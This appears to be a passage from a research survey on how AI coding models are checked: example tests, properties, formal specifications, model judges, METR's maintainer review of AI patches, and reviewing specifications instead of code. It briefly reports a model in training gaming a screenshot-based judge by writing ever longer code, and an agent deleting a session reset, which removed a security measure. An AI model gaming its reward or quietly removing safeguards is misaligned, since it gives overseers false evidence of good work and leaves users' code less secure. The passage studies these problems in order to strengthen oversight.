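The Qwen Team judges a reward by its scalability (whether developers can produce it cheaply for enough tasks), faithfulness (how much of the user's intention it reflects) and robustness (whether it stays accurate as the model learns to exploit it). The team argues that existing methods usually meet only two of these criteria. In the table, the ratings for example tests, model judges and experts follow the team's argument, while the ratings for properties and formal specifications are based on the experiments in earlier sections.

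| Check | Scalability | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example tests | High | Low | Fairly high |
| Properties | High if models write them | Limited to the stated rules, on many inputs | Resist hard-coded answers, but trivial programs can satisfy weak ones |
| Formal specifications | Low if people write them, higher if models do | Limited to the stated behaviour, on every permitted input | Very hard to fool the verifier, easy to exploit a weak specification |
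| Model judges | High | High | Low |
| Expert review | Low | High | High |

Properties and specifications mainly let a check cover more inputs. They help less with the parts of the user's intention that nobody has written down, so the team tried three other kinds of judge for those parts.

For web pages, a model scored each page against a list of about 26 requirements for function, appearance and layout. When the scoring model was given only code and screenshots, the model in training learned to write longer and longer code. This didn't happen when the scoring model clicked through the page in a browser.

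For everyday programming, the team used feedback from the company's engineers. Of the messages the engineers sent after their opening request, 20.0% expressed dissatisfaction, 3.5% expressed approval, and the rest were neutral. Training on this feedback raised the score on one private benchmark by 13.3 points. For large projects with loosely defined goals, an AI agent inspected the finished code, and training on examples it selected worked better than training on randomly chosen ones.

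These judges can assess qualities that a specification omits, but their verdicts lack the certainty of a proof. Combining them with stricter checks seems more sensible than using either alone.

### What maintainers object to

A patch can do what was asked and still be unsuitable for the project. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them who wrote each patch.

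The expert reviewers approved only 68% of the human patches, so expert review is inconsistent. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would still be rejected. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and each had a single attempt and could not respond to comments. METR expects better prompting to fix many of the problems, so the result is better evidence of what tests miss than of what current agents can do.

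The maintainers rejected patches mainly for not fixing the problem properly, breaking other code, or being of poor quality. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives more detail from a much smaller sample of 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, none of which METR found ready to merge. Four had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, two had other quality problems, and one got the main function wrong. METR estimated that each would take a person an average of 26 minutes to fix, while the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on such tasks.

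Properties and specifications could express some of these objections but not others:

| Objection | Could a property or specification express it? |
|---|---|
| The patch doesn't fix the problem | Yes, if someone has stated the behaviour it gets wrong |
| It breaks other code | Mostly. Properties of that code can fail, and differential testing can compare the old and new versions where nothing should change |
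| It lacks adequate tests | Not as a condition on the program's output, but a tool can plant bugs and count how many the tests catch |
| Its documentation is missing or poor | Only in part. A tool can check that documentation exists and run its examples, but can't prove that it is helpful |
| It has formatting or typing errors | Yes, and existing tools already check for these |
| It is verbose, brittle or hard to maintain | Mostly no. Limits on length or complexity are easy to state, but a model can meet them without making the code clearer |

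Stronger checks would help most with the first two objections. In METR's small sample, missing tests, poor documentation and formatting errors were about as common in patches that passed the developers' tests as in those that failed. More correct programs would probably still have many of these problems.

A reviewer may also object to something that no specification mentions. When the agent in SpecGuard's example deleted the session reset, a person reading the patch would have seen that it removed a security measure.

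### Reading a specification instead of the code

Since people can't read all the code that models write, one proposal is for them to review a short specification and let a verifier check the program against it. This saves the most work when a result is easier to describe than to compute. The specification for sorting, for instance, is the same for a ten-line program and a complicated parallel one. *SWE-Proof* has a similar example from the plotting library Matplotlib, a function that finds the box around a set of points. Its specification requires every point to lie inside the box and each side to touch at least one point.

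Reusing a specification increases the saving. If developers rewrite a function to make it faster, reviewers don't have to check its behaviour again as long as the specification stays the same and the new version verifies. In training, one specification can be used to check many programs. Tan's first Dafny run produced about 104 programs for each task. If reviewing a specification took 15 minutes, as it did for *CLEVER*'s annotators, the review time would be less than nine seconds per program.

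For small bug fixes, reading the specification is likely to take longer than reading the code. The median fix in SWE-bench Verified changes seven lines, while the median specification file in *SWE-Proof* has between 100 and 151 lines, depending on the verification system. These files also contain a reference program and proof annotations, which a reviewer could skip. But in the Python-based system, the specification alone averages 28.8 lines, compared with 21.1 for the program. The reviewer would also have to trust the axioms and trust that the verified program matches the real one.

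Some specifications are themselves programs, and are just as hard to read. One SpecGuard task concerned how Django interprets two-digit years in web dates. The Lean specification has 192 lines and includes a parser for three date formats, with rules for leap years. A reviewer could easily miss a bug in it. It is mainly useful as a second implementation to compare with the first, since the comparison doesn't require a person to understand every line.

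Specifications look more promising for larger patches, but they leave much of the code to a reviewer. In SWE-bench Pro, the median fix changes about 74 lines in three files, and the specifications cover only about 1.2 functions per task on average. A reviewer who read only the specification would skip most of the patch, including repetitive edits and changes to code that calls a function. They would learn little about whether these edits are clear, follow the project's conventions or break something the specification doesn't mention.

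Omissions are especially hard to catch in this kind of review, because a reader can check each line and find no mistake. The specifications that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote were usually right about the functions they covered, but often left out other required behaviour. To find such omissions, the reviewer has to compare the specification with the original request, and may need to know the codebase well enough to see which other functions the request affects. Translating the specification into English, as Amster and colleagues do, makes it easier to read but doesn't add what its author left out.

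User studies are needed to measure how much time people would save by reviewing specifications instead of code, and how many faults they would miss. METR's maintainers reviewed code, not specifications, and the person who audited SpecGuard's certificates knew Lean far better than most programmers do. A direct test would give some reviewers a set of faulty patches and others the specifications those patches satisfy, then compare how many faults each group found and how long they took. It should include both small and large fixes, and specifications with missing requirements as well as wrong ones, because the results probably differ across these cases.
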